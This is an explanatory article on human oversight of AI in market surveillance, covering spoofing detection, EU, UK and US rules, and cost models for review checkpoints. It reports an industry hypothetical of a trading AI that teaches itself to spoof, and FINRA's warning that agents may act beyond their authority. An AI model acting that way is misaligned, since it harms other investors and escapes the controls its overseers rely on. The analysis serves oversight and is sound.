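# Human oversight of AI in market surveillance and trading intervention

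## How market manipulation is detected and stopped

Market manipulation is trading or placing orders in a way that misleads others about supply, demand or price. Brokers, trading venues (exchanges and similar markets) and the regulators who supervise both are responsible for catching it. All of them use automated systems to search orders and trades for suspicious patterns, and some of those systems can also block an order or suspend an account. Human oversight here means that a person can understand, question and overturn a system's decisions.

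Manipulation does not require a completed trade. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains in *Market manipulation* that placing orders under false pretences or spreading misleading information can be enough. This is a large part of why surveillance is difficult, because there are far more orders than trades, and traders routinely cancel orders for good reasons.

### A spoofing example

Spoofing is placing orders that the trader plans to cancel, to move the price in favour of another order that the trader wants filled. The numbers that follow are invented.

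Buyers are offering up to £10.00 for a share, and sellers are asking at least £10.02. The order book (the venue's list of orders still waiting to trade) shows 6,000 shares on each side within five pence of those prices. A trader owns 2,000 shares and wants to sell them for more than £10.00 each.

At 10:00:00 the trader enters an order to sell the 2,000 shares at £10.05. A fifth of a second later the same trader enters orders to buy 40,000 shares at £9.97 and £9.98. The order book now has buy orders for 46,000 shares and sell orders for 8,000. Other traders, many of them running algorithms that track this balance, take it for a surge in demand and start paying more. At 10:00:02 the price reaches £10.05 and someone buys the 2,000 shares. Three tenths of a second later, the trader cancels all the buy orders, and the price falls back to £10.00. Those orders were never likely to trade, because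 every buyer offering a higher price was ahead of them.

The sale brought in £20,100 instead of £20,000. The extra £100 is small, but a program can repeat the manipulation every minute and make £48,000 in an eight-hour session.

The trade records show only one sale of 2,000 shares at the going price. They omit the 40,000 shares because nobody traded them. The order records include them, but a market maker (a firm that quotes prices to buy and to sell throughout the day) could leave the same trace. It might place a sell order at £10.05 and large buy orders at lower prices, then quickly withdraw when the price jumps and its risk limits require it to pull back. The order records don't show whether the trader ever wanted the 40,000 shares, so evidence of that has to come from repeated behaviour (a market maker's large orders sometimes fill, but a spoofer's almost never do), the trading program's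 code, and messages between colleagues.

*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the EU's main law on market abuse, lists indicators of manipulation but states that they do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. The first test under EU law is whether a trader's orders gave a misleading signal, while US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. But a trader in the EU can defend the orders by showing, among other things, a legitimate reason for them, so purpose matters in both places.

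Several other forms of manipulation are common. Layering is spoofing with the false orders spread over several price levels, so that they look like interest from many people. In wash trading, the same person, or people acting together, take both sides of a trade, which makes a rarely traded share look actively traded. Marking the close means trading in the last moments of a session to shift the closing price, which funds and many derivative contracts use for valuation. A manipulator can also act in one market and profit in another. Markets Media's *Finra Taps AI to Stop Mini Manipulation* describes traders who layer orders in a share to get a better price on an option (a contract whose value depends on that share).

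### From the alert to the intervention

Suppose the spoofer trades through a London broker on a London exchange. The table shows how the case would proceed. The times are rough orders of magnitude, and only the timing of the report comes from the law.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens in the example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | Broker and venue | Both record each order and each cancellation | Milliseconds |
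| Alert | Surveillance system at the broker, the venue or both | The system flags large buy orders that vanish after small sales | Seconds, or overnight |
| Triage | Analyst or ranking software | The alert moves ahead of weaker ones in the queue | Minutes to hours |
| Investigation | Analyst at the broker or venue | The analyst replays the order book and studies the client's history | Days to weeks |
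| Report | Broker or venue, to the regulator | The firm sends its suspicion with its reasons | Without delay once the suspicion is reasonable |
| Regulator's enquiry | Regulator | Staff combine the report with data from other firms | Months or years |
| Intervention | Any of them | A blocked order, a suspended account, a ban | Milliseconds to years |

The stages up to the report follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), and the UK keeps its own version. The regulation requires brokers and venues to monitor all orders and transactions. The record they analyse includes changed and cancelled orders, without which nobody could detect the spoof.

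The broker knows the client and sees every order that client sends through it, to any market. The venue sees everyone's orders in its order book but knows less about the person behind each one. The regulation makes both responsible for assessing the same order, so a single spoof can lead to two reports.

Under the regulation, an alert indicates activity that needs further analysis. Firms should not pass every alert to the regulator. They have to judge case by case whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the rules require some human analysis as part of that judgment. Venues must have software that can replay the order book, so an analyst can watch the 40,000 shares appear, the price climb and the orders vanish. The analyst can also compare the orders with the client's usual order size and trading habits over the past year.

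If the firm still suspects manipulation after reviewing the trading, it sends a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR), which describes the orders, identifies the people involved and gives the reasons for suspicion. The firm may not delay the report to collect more suspicious trades. It must also keep the client from learning of the report, so it can't ask the client questions that would reveal it. The analyst therefore has to judge the client's purpose without being able to question the client freely.

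Regulators also look for manipulation themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK markets, chose a commercial system, OneTick Surveillance, for this purpose and to help supervise the reporting of suspicious transactions and orders (STORs), according to A-Team Insight. In the United States, much of this work is done by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its chief executive, Cook, writes in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that FINRA watches trading for 26 self-regulatory organisations that run 35 stock and options exchanges. This lets it connect false orders on one exchange to a profitable sale on another, which neither exchange could do from its own data.

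The regulator's part is usually the slowest. Smith (2026), who heads complex investigations at FINRA, told a committee of the US Congress in *Statement of Bryan Smith* that piecing together the transactions in a complex international fraud often takes months or years. Smith was talking about fraud in general, and a spoof in one share leaves a much clearer record. But India's securities regulator took action against a JPMorgan unit six days after its systems flagged the trading, according to an unnamed source in Chakraborty and Bhatia, in *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*.

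The table lists intervention last, but it can happen earlier, and the fastest interventions rest on the least evidence. A broker's automatic control can block the spoofer's next order within milliseconds, before any analyst has opened the alert, while a ban may follow a year of investigation.

### What rules, models and agents each do

Regulators receive more trading data than people could read. The FCA takes in over 8 billion transaction reports a year and 400 million order book messages a day, according to *Composing the future* (Holland, 2025), a speech by its director of market oversight. Reading one day's messages would take nearly 14,000 people, each reading one message a second for eight hours. In the US, FINRA's *Technology* page gives a peak of 600 billion transactions a day. Software therefore has to make the first selection, and people will probably never see what it doesn't select.

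The oldest kind of software applies fixed thresholds. A rule for the example might flag any account that, five times in ten minutes, cancels buy orders totaling at least ten times the size of a sale within one second of that sale. The spoofer's orders are twenty times the size of the sale and disappear after 0.3 seconds, so the alert comes in the fifth round, at about 10:04. A tester can read such a rule and check that the code applies it, and an analyst can explain to an inspector exactly why it triggered an alert.

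The same clarity makes a rule easy to evade. A spoofer who waits 1.1 seconds before cancelling won't trigger the alert. A nervous market maker who withdraws quickly on a volatile morning will set it off repeatedly. Thresholds can also rest on a wrong assumption about where manipulation happens. Markets Media reports that some firms assume trading above a certain volume can't be manipulated, but that FINRA has seen cases where it was.

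Machine-learning models learn from examples instead. FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), an interview with two of the people who led FINRA's switch to these models, describes how the team converted 11 rule-based patterns into eight models built on neural networks, programs whose many internal weights adjust as they process labelled examples. The team treated the problem much like image recognition, reasoning that if a person could see from a chart why some trading deserved attention, a model could learn to pick it out too. A spoofer who waits 1.1 seconds instead of 0.3 hardly changes the chart, so a well-trained model has a fair chance of flagging the trading in either case.

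According to the interview, FINRA had few known cases of some kinds of manipulation, so its data scientists had to find or construct more before they could train a model. Testing also became harder because a neural network, unlike rule-based code, can't be checked against a written rule. The team had to work out new ways to test the models before launch and monitor them afterwards. FINRA's staff review everything the models flag and decide with the data scientists which examples to use for retraining, a step that FINRA did not expect ever to automate. The reviewers' judgments therefore affect later versions of the model, and an alert they misjudge can end up in the next version's training data.

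That was in 2022. In a more recent account, Cook says FINRA runs many AI algorithms over hundreds of billions of market events a day, then investigates or, where it lacks jurisdiction, refers the matter to the SEC or another agency. FINRA's chief information officer says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that the organisation now uses AI in dozens of areas, some experimental and many in production. None of these accounts gives a rate of false positives (alerts about legitimate trading) or missed cases, so they show that the models are in use but provide little evidence of how well they work.

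The newest systems are language-model agents. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can write and summarise. An agent is a language model connected to databases and other tools, which it uses over several steps to complete a task. Given the 10:04 alert, an agent could fetch the client's trading history, check for news about the company and draft a summary for the analyst. It would mostly do triage and early investigation, after a rule or another model had flagged the case.

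There are fewer documented examples here. The FCA's chief executive announced in June that it is exploring agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets (Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). By November, National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) had reported that the agent will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions, and that the aim is to free supervisors for more complex work. Both describe a plan that has no results yet. FINRA opened FILLIP, its language-model chat tool, to all staff in May 2025. Cook's list of its uses includes summarising, comparing documents and reviewing the risks of member firms, but not judging alerts about manipulation.

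Exchanges describe a similar division of labour. Karunatilleke, Pell and Stancliffe Bird, who work for the London Stock Exchange's parent company, expect AI to rank alerts, summarise findings and speed up triage. They do not expect systems to report suspicious activity by themselves in the near to medium term, and want people to keep a final "four-eyes" check, in which a second person reviews anything before it goes out. The company also sells surveillance systems, so the forecast partly describes its own products. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found a similar pattern across finance. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

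### One alert under three degrees of human control

By 10:04, the broker's system has flagged the account and recommended blocking its orders. The analyst on duty will need twelve minutes to reach the alert and decide.

With a human in the loop, the block waits until the analyst approves it. An innocent market maker is unaffected, but a spoofer completes twelve more rounds during the wait, and other investors lose another £1,200.

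With a human on the loop, the system blocks the account at once while the analyst watches and can reverse the block. This stops a spoofer from profiting further. But suppose the client is a market maker holding 50,000 shares, and the price drops ten pence during the twelve minutes it cannot sell. It loses £5,000, and reversing the block does not recover the money.

Under full automation, the system blocks the account without anyone monitoring it. The block remains until the client complains or someone finds it in a later check, possibly the next day.

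These labels apply to individual decisions, not whole systems. In a single case, the broker in the example might let software rank alerts unmonitored, let it block orders with a human on the loop, and require a person's approval before sending a STOR. Readers therefore learn little from a firm's claim to have "a human in the loop" unless the firm names the decision.

In an FCA speech, Holland called a human in the loop "essential" because a machine may fail to recognise behaviour that an analyst would know to be deceptive. Three months later, the FCA's chief executive told trading firms that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision" (Rathi (2026), in *Renaissance at market speed*). Rathi was talking about AI in trading, though he also asked firms for surveillance that works at market speed. Both can be right, because some decisions can wait longer than others. Little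 is lost if a second person spends an hour reviewing a STOR, but the spoofer's 40,000 shares are gone from the order book in just over two seconds.

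## What the rules require of the human reviewer

EU and UK law require people to take part in market surveillance, but the rule is brief and older than most of the AI it now applies to. Article 3(4) of the European Commission's 2016 regulation requires brokers and venues to ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis" when they monitor trading and identify possible manipulation. The preamble adds that appropriately trained staff should do this analysis, and accepts that the overall process will probably need some automation.

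The EU regulation was still in force in July 2026. The UK version, which appears in the FCA's *Article 3 Prevention, monitoring and detection* (2021), differs only in details, such as naming the FCA as the regulator.

### What counts as an appropriate level

The regulation doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't set a minimum review time per alert or a share of alerts that a person must open. A firm's systems must be proportionate to the size and nature of its business, and the firm must be able to justify them to the regulator on request, including their level of automation.

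Suppose a broker's system produces 200 alerts a day, and the broker has two analysts with seven hours each for reviews. If they open every alert, they have just over four minutes for each, which may barely be enough to replay the order book. If software dismisses 150, they have nearly 17 minutes for each of the other 50, enough for a proper look, but no human ever sees the 150. Either arrangement could be "appropriate", depending on what the dismissed alerts contain.

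The rules are tighter for reports than for dismissals. A STOR must rest on facts and analysis that take account of all the information available to the firm. A model's score of 94 out of 100 for an account may be how the firm noticed the trading, but it is not a reason to suspect it. Someone at the firm must therefore be able to explain the trading itself. A language model could draft that explanation, but the human analysis would then have to include checking the draft against the orders.

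For dismissals, a firm could argue that Article 3(4) requires human analysis somewhere in the process, but not for every alert. If so, it might be enough for people to set the thresholds and check a sample of dismissed alerts. The wording allows this reading, but offers little support to a firm whose staff never look at dismissed alerts.

Article 3(5) extends the human-analysis requirement from detecting manipulation to preventing it, but only for trading venues. An exchange whose software rejects a spoofer's orders must include an appropriate level of human analysis in its arrangements for doing so. Article 3(5) doesn't apply to a broker whose software rejects the same orders, even though the client is equally unable to trade. Other rules may still cover the broker's block, including data-protection law and the rules on kill switches (controls that cancel a trader's orders and stop new ones).

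### When a vendor's agent closes the alerts

Under Article 3(7), a broker may delegate data analysis and alert generation to an outside provider, but it remains fully responsible. It must keep enough expertise to judge the provider's work and have direct access to all relevant information about the analysis and the alerts. Article 3(6) allows more within a corporate group, where a broker can delegate all monitoring, detection and identification to a sister company, but neither paragraph covers venues.

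Suppose the vendor adds an AI agent that reads the 200 alerts, closes 150 and sends the broker the remaining 50. The vendor could describe the agent as a second filter. If the original software had used stricter thresholds, it would have produced only 50 alerts, and nobody would have said that the vendor had closed any.

That description is fair for an agent that removes duplicates, but less convincing for one that closes an alert because it has concluded that the client is a market maker with a good reason to withdraw its orders. The second agent is doing the further analysis that an alert calls for. Judging whether the trading is suspicious looks like part of detection and identification, which the regulation lets brokers delegate only within their own group. The regulation doesn't mention agents, so this is an inference from its wording, and a regulator could disagree.

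The answer may also depend on who runs the software. A broker that licenses the agent, runs it on its own systems and sets the criteria for closing alerts can say that it is using a tool, not delegating. It would still have to show an appropriate level of human analysis under Article 3(4). Under either paragraph, it is safer for the agent to recommend closures and the broker's own staff to decide. A broker that can see only the 50 alerts the agent leaves open has a more obvious problem, because it lacks the direct access that Article 3(7) requires.

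### The American duty to supervise

US brokers have a more general duty under FINRA Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. The rule also requires a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam) to review the firm's transactions, though the firm can use a risk-based system to decide which ones need detailed review.

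In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) discusses how this duty applies to generative AI. It suggests that firms log what the model receives and produces, and have people regularly check the output for errors and bias. It warns that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, and that a long chain of steps can make a result hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, but doesn't specify where. The report creates no new requirements, but a broker that let an agent close alerts unsupervised would find it hard to argue that its system was "reasonably designed".

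In the same report, FINRA found firms that reviewed alerts late or gave the work too few staff and too little training. Others missed patterns that ran over several days or across several clients. An agent might help find those patterns, since it can search more history than an analyst has time to read. But it wouldn't fix the shortage of trained staff, who would also have to check the agent's work.

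In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists surveillance agents among the types of AI agent that brokers are beginning to explore, "with varying levels of human oversight". The post, which InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates to January, warns that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An analyst may remember, for example, that a client always trades heavily on the day a share index changes its members, even though nobody wrote that down.

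FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a New York conference in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", IT Brew reports. He also wanted each firm to have people who are accountable for AI processes and who look at the results. His remarks were not a formal notice, but they agree with the oversight report.

### What the FCA expects

Holland called a human in the loop "essential" because a machine may miss deceptive behaviour and will try to maximise profitability. The second reason applies more to AI that trades than to AI that looks for manipulation. In the speech, Holland placed responsibility for AI models on firms but didn't specify which decisions need a human.

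The FCA's October 2026 guidance on AI across financial services adds no new rules. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA regards a human in the loop as an important safeguard but warns firms not to rely too heavily on a person stepping in. If people keep having to correct a model, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it.

Suppose, for example, that a model wrongly recommends suspending 40 accounts a month and reviewers catch 30 of the mistakes. Ten innocent clients still have their accounts suspended. If the firm improves the model so that it makes 20 mistakes, and reviewers still catch three-quarters of them, that number falls to five. With the original model, reviewers would have to catch 35 of the 40 mistakes to get the same result.

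National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the guidance also calls for meaningful oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision. An analyst in that position might see that the model is wrong but be unable to do anything about it.

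In February, industry participants told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model is breaking down as AI use grows, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026). If the broker's 200 daily alerts became 2,000, for example, its two analysts would have 25 seconds for each. But removing the human altogether would also be difficult. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance, considers full autonomy unlikely to fit well with the current UK framework. Firms that can't review everything will therefore have to choose what people review.

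### What carries over from AI that trades

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is an industry-led body that publishes standards for wholesale markets. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) examines AI that influences prices and orders, but not surveillance tools. The paper draws on discussions with FMSB members, so it is better evidence of how firms describe their controls than of how well those controls work.

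FMSB expects firms to reach practical limits in explaining how complex models work, so it wants them to concentrate on monitoring what the models produce. This works well for price forecasts. If a model predicts that a share will trade at £10.02 in one minute, the firm can compare the prediction with the actual price a minute later. But if a surveillance model dismisses an alert about a real spoofer, the mistake stays hidden unless someone investigates. To judge a surveillance model by its output, a firm therefore needs people to examine some of the alerts that the model dismissed.

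The review also relies on controls that are separate from the AI, such as a maximum order size. In one of its hypothetical cases, a market-making program learns by trial and error that placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them affects whether its real orders fill. This is spoofing, which nobody instructed the program to do. FMSB's remedy is an independent layer of controls that can detect prohibited patterns.

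Market surveillance is one of those controls. FMSB says firms in wholesale markets haven't yet made AI part of the control layer, and warns that the risks would change if they did. Its warning is mainly about controls that act during trading, but the concern also applies to surveillance, where FINRA already uses neural networks. If one AI model trades and another looks for manipulation, the human reviewer may be the only check that doesn't depend on a model. The firm therefore has a reason to show reviewers the underlying orders as well as the second model's summary.

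### Data-protection law and the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

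Blocking one order from a private investor for a few seconds probably isn't significant enough for Article 22, but suspending that investor's account for a week while prices fall probably is. Article 22 doesn't protect companies, so a market-making firm that loses £5,000 during a mistaken block would have to rely on its contract with the broker or on other rules.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a firm to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each suspension. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

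A vendor might give each individual client a manipulation score, and a broker might suspend accounts that score above 90, with an analyst required to approve each suspension. If the analyst has approved 400 out of 400, the score may be the real decision under the court's reasoning in SCHUFA, despite the analyst's approval. SCHUFA was about credit, and a court could distinguish surveillance from it. But the SCHUFA court focused on how much the score determined what happened next, which is just as relevant to a trading account.

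Under guidance from the EU's data-protection authorities, human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and a firm assessing this must consider how far the decision results from profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's behaviour or characteristics. UK law is more permissive than the GDPR because it generally allows significant automated decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The firm must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These rights can conflict with the ban on tipping off a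 client about a STOR.

The EU AI Act describes the human overseer in the most detail, but it applies to very few surveillance systems. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it), and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

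Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, doesn't mention market surveillance tools, although trade articles sometimes describe them as high-risk. Its financial entries cover credit scoring (with an exception for detecting financial fraud) and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A broker's tool for monitoring clients' orders therefore falls outside the list in most cases. But the employment entry covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, so it could include a bank's surveillance of its own traders. The law-enforcement entry covers some systems that profile people or assess evidence in criminal cases, so it could include tools at a regulator with criminal powers.

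An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

| Situation | Data-protection rules on automated decisions | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks one order from a private investor | Probably not, because the effect is small | No |
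| Software suspends a private investor's account for a week | Probably yes | No |
| Software suspends a company's account | No, unless it also makes a significant decision about an individual | No |
| A bank's software monitors its own traders | Yes, if it makes a significant decision about a trader | Possibly, from December 2027 |
| A regulator's software profiles a suspect in a criminal case | Separate law-enforcement rules apply | Possibly, from December 2027 |

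### A working test of real oversight

Together, these rules support a test of human oversight, though none of them gives a complete one. Oversight is real when the reviewer has the evidence, time, competence and authority to decide differently from the AI, and sometimes makes a different decision.

To assess an alert for possible spoofing, a reviewer needs to see the order book replay, the client's trading history and the reason the system flagged the account. A reviewer who sees only a score and an "approve" button has no basis for disagreeing with the system. The reviewer also needs to know enough about trading to distinguish spoofing from a market maker's legitimate order cancellations, and enough about the model to know when it tends to be wrong. The European Commission's regulation requires regular training for the staff who do this work.

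No rule sets a minimum review time, so a firm has to measure how long a sound review takes. If an experienced analyst needs twelve minutes to reach a sound decision and the queue allows four, the reviewer fails the time test, however skilled. Speed also matters when the system acts before a person reviews the decision. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, suggests asking whether a person would notice and fix a problem before it causes harm. By that standard, reversing the market maker's block after twelve minutes is too late.

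Authority means that the reviewer can reject the recommendation and the rejection takes effect. Analysts have a reason to approve a suspension if they can approve it alone but need a manager's signature to refuse it, or if they can agree with one click but must write a page to disagree.

The last part of the test, that the reviewer sometimes decides otherwise, is evidence that the other parts are working, not a legal requirement. How to interpret that evidence depends on how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who notices half of its mistakes should reject about ten of 400 recommendations. The chance of that reviewer rejecting none is about 1 in 25,000, so the analyst who approved all 400 is almost certainly not checking that well. But if the model is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the same reviewer would reject none about 82% of the time. The firm therefore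 needs an estimate of the model's error rate that doesn't come from the reviewer's own decisions.

### Who is accountable when oversight fails

The firm is primarily accountable, and under the European Commission's regulation it remains responsible even when an outside provider generates its alerts. The STOR form has fields for the name and position of the person in charge of submitting the report. This identifies an individual to the regulator but doesn't make that person liable for the firm's whole surveillance system.

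In the UK, the FCA can also take action against a senior manager if the firm breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Mills Review leaves this regime unchanged, although the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. According to Mondaq, the FCA's October guidance treats it as good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. They don't have to be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge what their teams are doing. For AI that trades, FMSB recommends two named owners, one for the code and one for how the business uses it.

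One objection is that the human reviewer may be there mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

This could happen in surveillance. Suppose a manager cuts a team from four analysts to two, which reduces the time for each alert from just over eight minutes to just over four. The system recommends closing the spoofer's alert because the client is registered as a market maker, and the analyst agrees. The spoofer continues for another 15 trading days and takes £720,000, at £48,000 a day. The record of the closed alert names the analyst, but the staffing decision is recorded in a budget that nobody thinks to check.

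A fairer approach is to hold people accountable for what they could have changed. The analyst should answer for ignoring evidence on the screen, the manager for the four-minute limit, and whoever approved the model for letting it treat "registered as a market maker" as a sufficient explanation. The UK regime makes this possible because it covers what senior managers did as well as who closed the alert. But it also lets managers defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable steps, and appointing a reviewer is an easy step to cite. A manager could therefore avoid blame even if the analyst was too overloaded to protect the market.

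Firms can reduce this risk by having the responsible manager approve each reviewer's expected workload in writing. Analysts also need a way to mark an alert as undecided when they run out of time, but few will use it if every undecided alert counts against their daily target.

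## Choosing which decisions need human approval

A checkpoint is a point where the process stops until a named person makes a decision. Checkpoints take time and a firm has a limited number of reviewers, so it has to choose which decisions are worth delaying for a person's judgement.

The table rates eight decisions that could have a checkpoint. The ratings are rough and describe typical cases. A temporary hold (last column) is a restriction that the system imposes immediately and a person must then confirm or release.

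| Decision | Time available | Can the firm or regulator undo it? | Cost of a wrong act | Cost of delay | When a person should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a detection threshold | Days or weeks | Yes, but it may already have missed cases | High, because it affects every later alert | Usually low | Before |
| Closing an alert | Hours or days | Yes, if someone thinks to reopen it | High if the trading was manipulative | Low | Before the closure becomes final |
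| Escalating an alert to an investigator | Minutes or hours | Yes | An investigator's time | Moderate | No approval needed |
| Filing a STOR | Hours or days | Hardly, because the regulator already has the client's name | Moderate to high | Moderate, and the firm may break the law | Before |
| Cancelling an order | Milliseconds or seconds | Partly, because a new order goes to the back of the queue | Usually low | High | Afterwards |
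| Halting a market | Seconds | Trading can resume, but missed trades are lost | Very high, because everyone has to stop | High | During a short automatic halt |
| Suspending an account | Minutes | Access can return, but losses remain | High | High | During a temporary hold |
| Banning a trader | Days to months | Partly, because lost income and reputation may not return | Very high | Low if a restriction is already in place | Before |

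*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses similar criteria for automated decisions in software security and treats reversibility as the most important. In trading, it helps to consider separately whether an action and its effects can be reversed. A broker can restore a suspended account in seconds, but that doesn't return the £5,000 that the market maker in the earlier example lost while it couldn't sell.

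Ghanem measures urgency by comparing the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs. The spoofer's false orders are gone within seconds, so nobody can approve each cancellation first. A ban allows much more time. India's securities regulator acted against the JPMorgan unit six days after the alert, so an extra hour for a second person to check the case would have added little delay. Chakraborty and Bhatia report that the regulator has since lifted the trading ban after impounding the alleged gains.

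### What a five-minute review costs and saves

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, here the average loss over many similar cases. The calculation uses how often each misses a real failure or raises a false alarm, the loss from those mistakes, and how likely a real failure is. A simplified version works for trading interventions. The numbers below are illustrative.

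Suppose a system flags an account whose trading has a 0.6 probability of being manipulative. If it is, other investors lose $2,000 a minute until someone stops it. A review takes five minutes, and reviewers correct 80% of wrong interventions.

If the system waits for the review, a manipulator has five more minutes to act. The expected cost of the delay is 0.6 × $2,000 × 5 = $6,000.

The review also prevents some wrong interventions. The client is innocent with probability 0.4, and the reviewer corrects the mistake 80% of the time. The expected saving is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times the cost of a wrong intervention.

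If wrongly cancelling an order costs $1,000, review saves only $320. Delay costs $6,000, so the system should cancel the order without waiting. But if wrongly suspending an account costs $500,000, perhaps because the client can't sell while prices fall, review saves $160,000 and a person should decide first. Review is worth the delay when a wrong intervention costs more than $18,750.

### Holding the account while a person decides

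The firm can also use a temporary hold to avoid most of the harm from waiting for approval. The system blocks the account's new orders at once, and a person then has five minutes to confirm the suspension or release the account.

A manipulator can't trade during those five minutes, but an innocent client loses some trading time. If a wrongful hold costs $500 a minute, its expected cost is 0.4 × $500 × 5 = $1,000, compared with $6,000 for leaving the account open during the review. A person still decides whether to impose the $500,000 suspension.

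A narrower hold may do even less harm. In the earlier example, a hold on only new buy orders would have stopped the spoofer's 40,000 false orders while letting the market maker sell its 50,000 shares.

The five-minute limit has to leave enough time for a real decision. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes the time a person takes to acknowledge a handover from the time they need to gain competent control. An analyst who clicks "accept" after 30 seconds but needs six minutes to load and read the order book has missed the deadline.

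The firm also needs a rule for when nobody responds in time. Continuing the hold has the lower expected cost, at $200 for each further minute compared with $1,200 if it ends. But a hold that continues overnight is a suspension that nobody approved, and because the client bears the cost, the firm has little reason to staff the desk. Ghanem's example of an acceptable automatic block is one that stops traffic from a network source and expires by itself.

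One compromise for trading is to extend the hold once, call a second named person, and release the account if that person doesn't respond either. This will occasionally let a manipulator back in, but no client will stay suspended just because nobody at the firm answered.

A market halt can follow the same design. Software stops trading for a few minutes, and a person decides whether to extend the halt. The automatic halt must be shorter or the evidence stronger, because a mistake harms everyone in the market.

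### When reviewers correct almost nothing

Whether suspensions are worth reviewing depends on what share of mistakes reviewers correct. If they correct only 2%, review saves 0.4 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $4,000, which is less than the $6,000 cost of delay.

The next table gives the total expected cost of each option, including the harm that occurs during the review and the wrong interventions that reviewers fail to correct.

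| Option | Order cancellation, reviewers correct 80% | Account suspension, reviewers correct 80% | Account suspension, reviewers correct 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts at once | $400 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| A person decides first | $6,080 | $46,000 | $202,000 |
| Temporary hold, then a person decides | Not considered | $41,000 | $197,000 |
| Cheapest option | Act at once | Temporary hold | Temporary hold, but only just |

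All three options cost about $200,000, almost entirely because innocent clients lose access to their accounts. With the weak reviewers, automatic suspension costs $2,000 less than waiting for their approval, but that small saving is not a good reason to remove them.

Leaving the account open costs an expected $1,200 a minute, so it would have to stay open for nearly three hours to do as much harm as an automatic suspension. A firm with such weak reviewers shouldn't suspend accounts on a 0.6 probability at all. It could cancel suspicious orders automatically and use the time to investigate properly.

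A cost comparison also sets a low standard for reviewers when a mistake is very expensive. Waiting for a reviewer to approve the suspension saves more than it costs once reviewers correct more than 3% of the mistaken suspensions. Reviewers who correct 4% would meet that standard, but 96% of the wrongly flagged clients would still be suspended.

*Agent Reliability Profiles* notes that if approvals are a formality, a system has more autonomy in practice than it has under the firm's policy. It also reports that the value of human approval varies with workload, screen design and the reviewer's familiarity with the task. A firm therefore can't rely on somebody else's 80% figure and has to measure how often its own reviewers correct mistakes under their normal workload.

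### How the answer changes with the assumptions

A 0.6 probability of manipulation is high for an ordinary alert. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts in trade surveillance and money-laundering checks are false positives. In the paper's own test on synthetic data, the best conventional model was right about half the time when it flagged an account.

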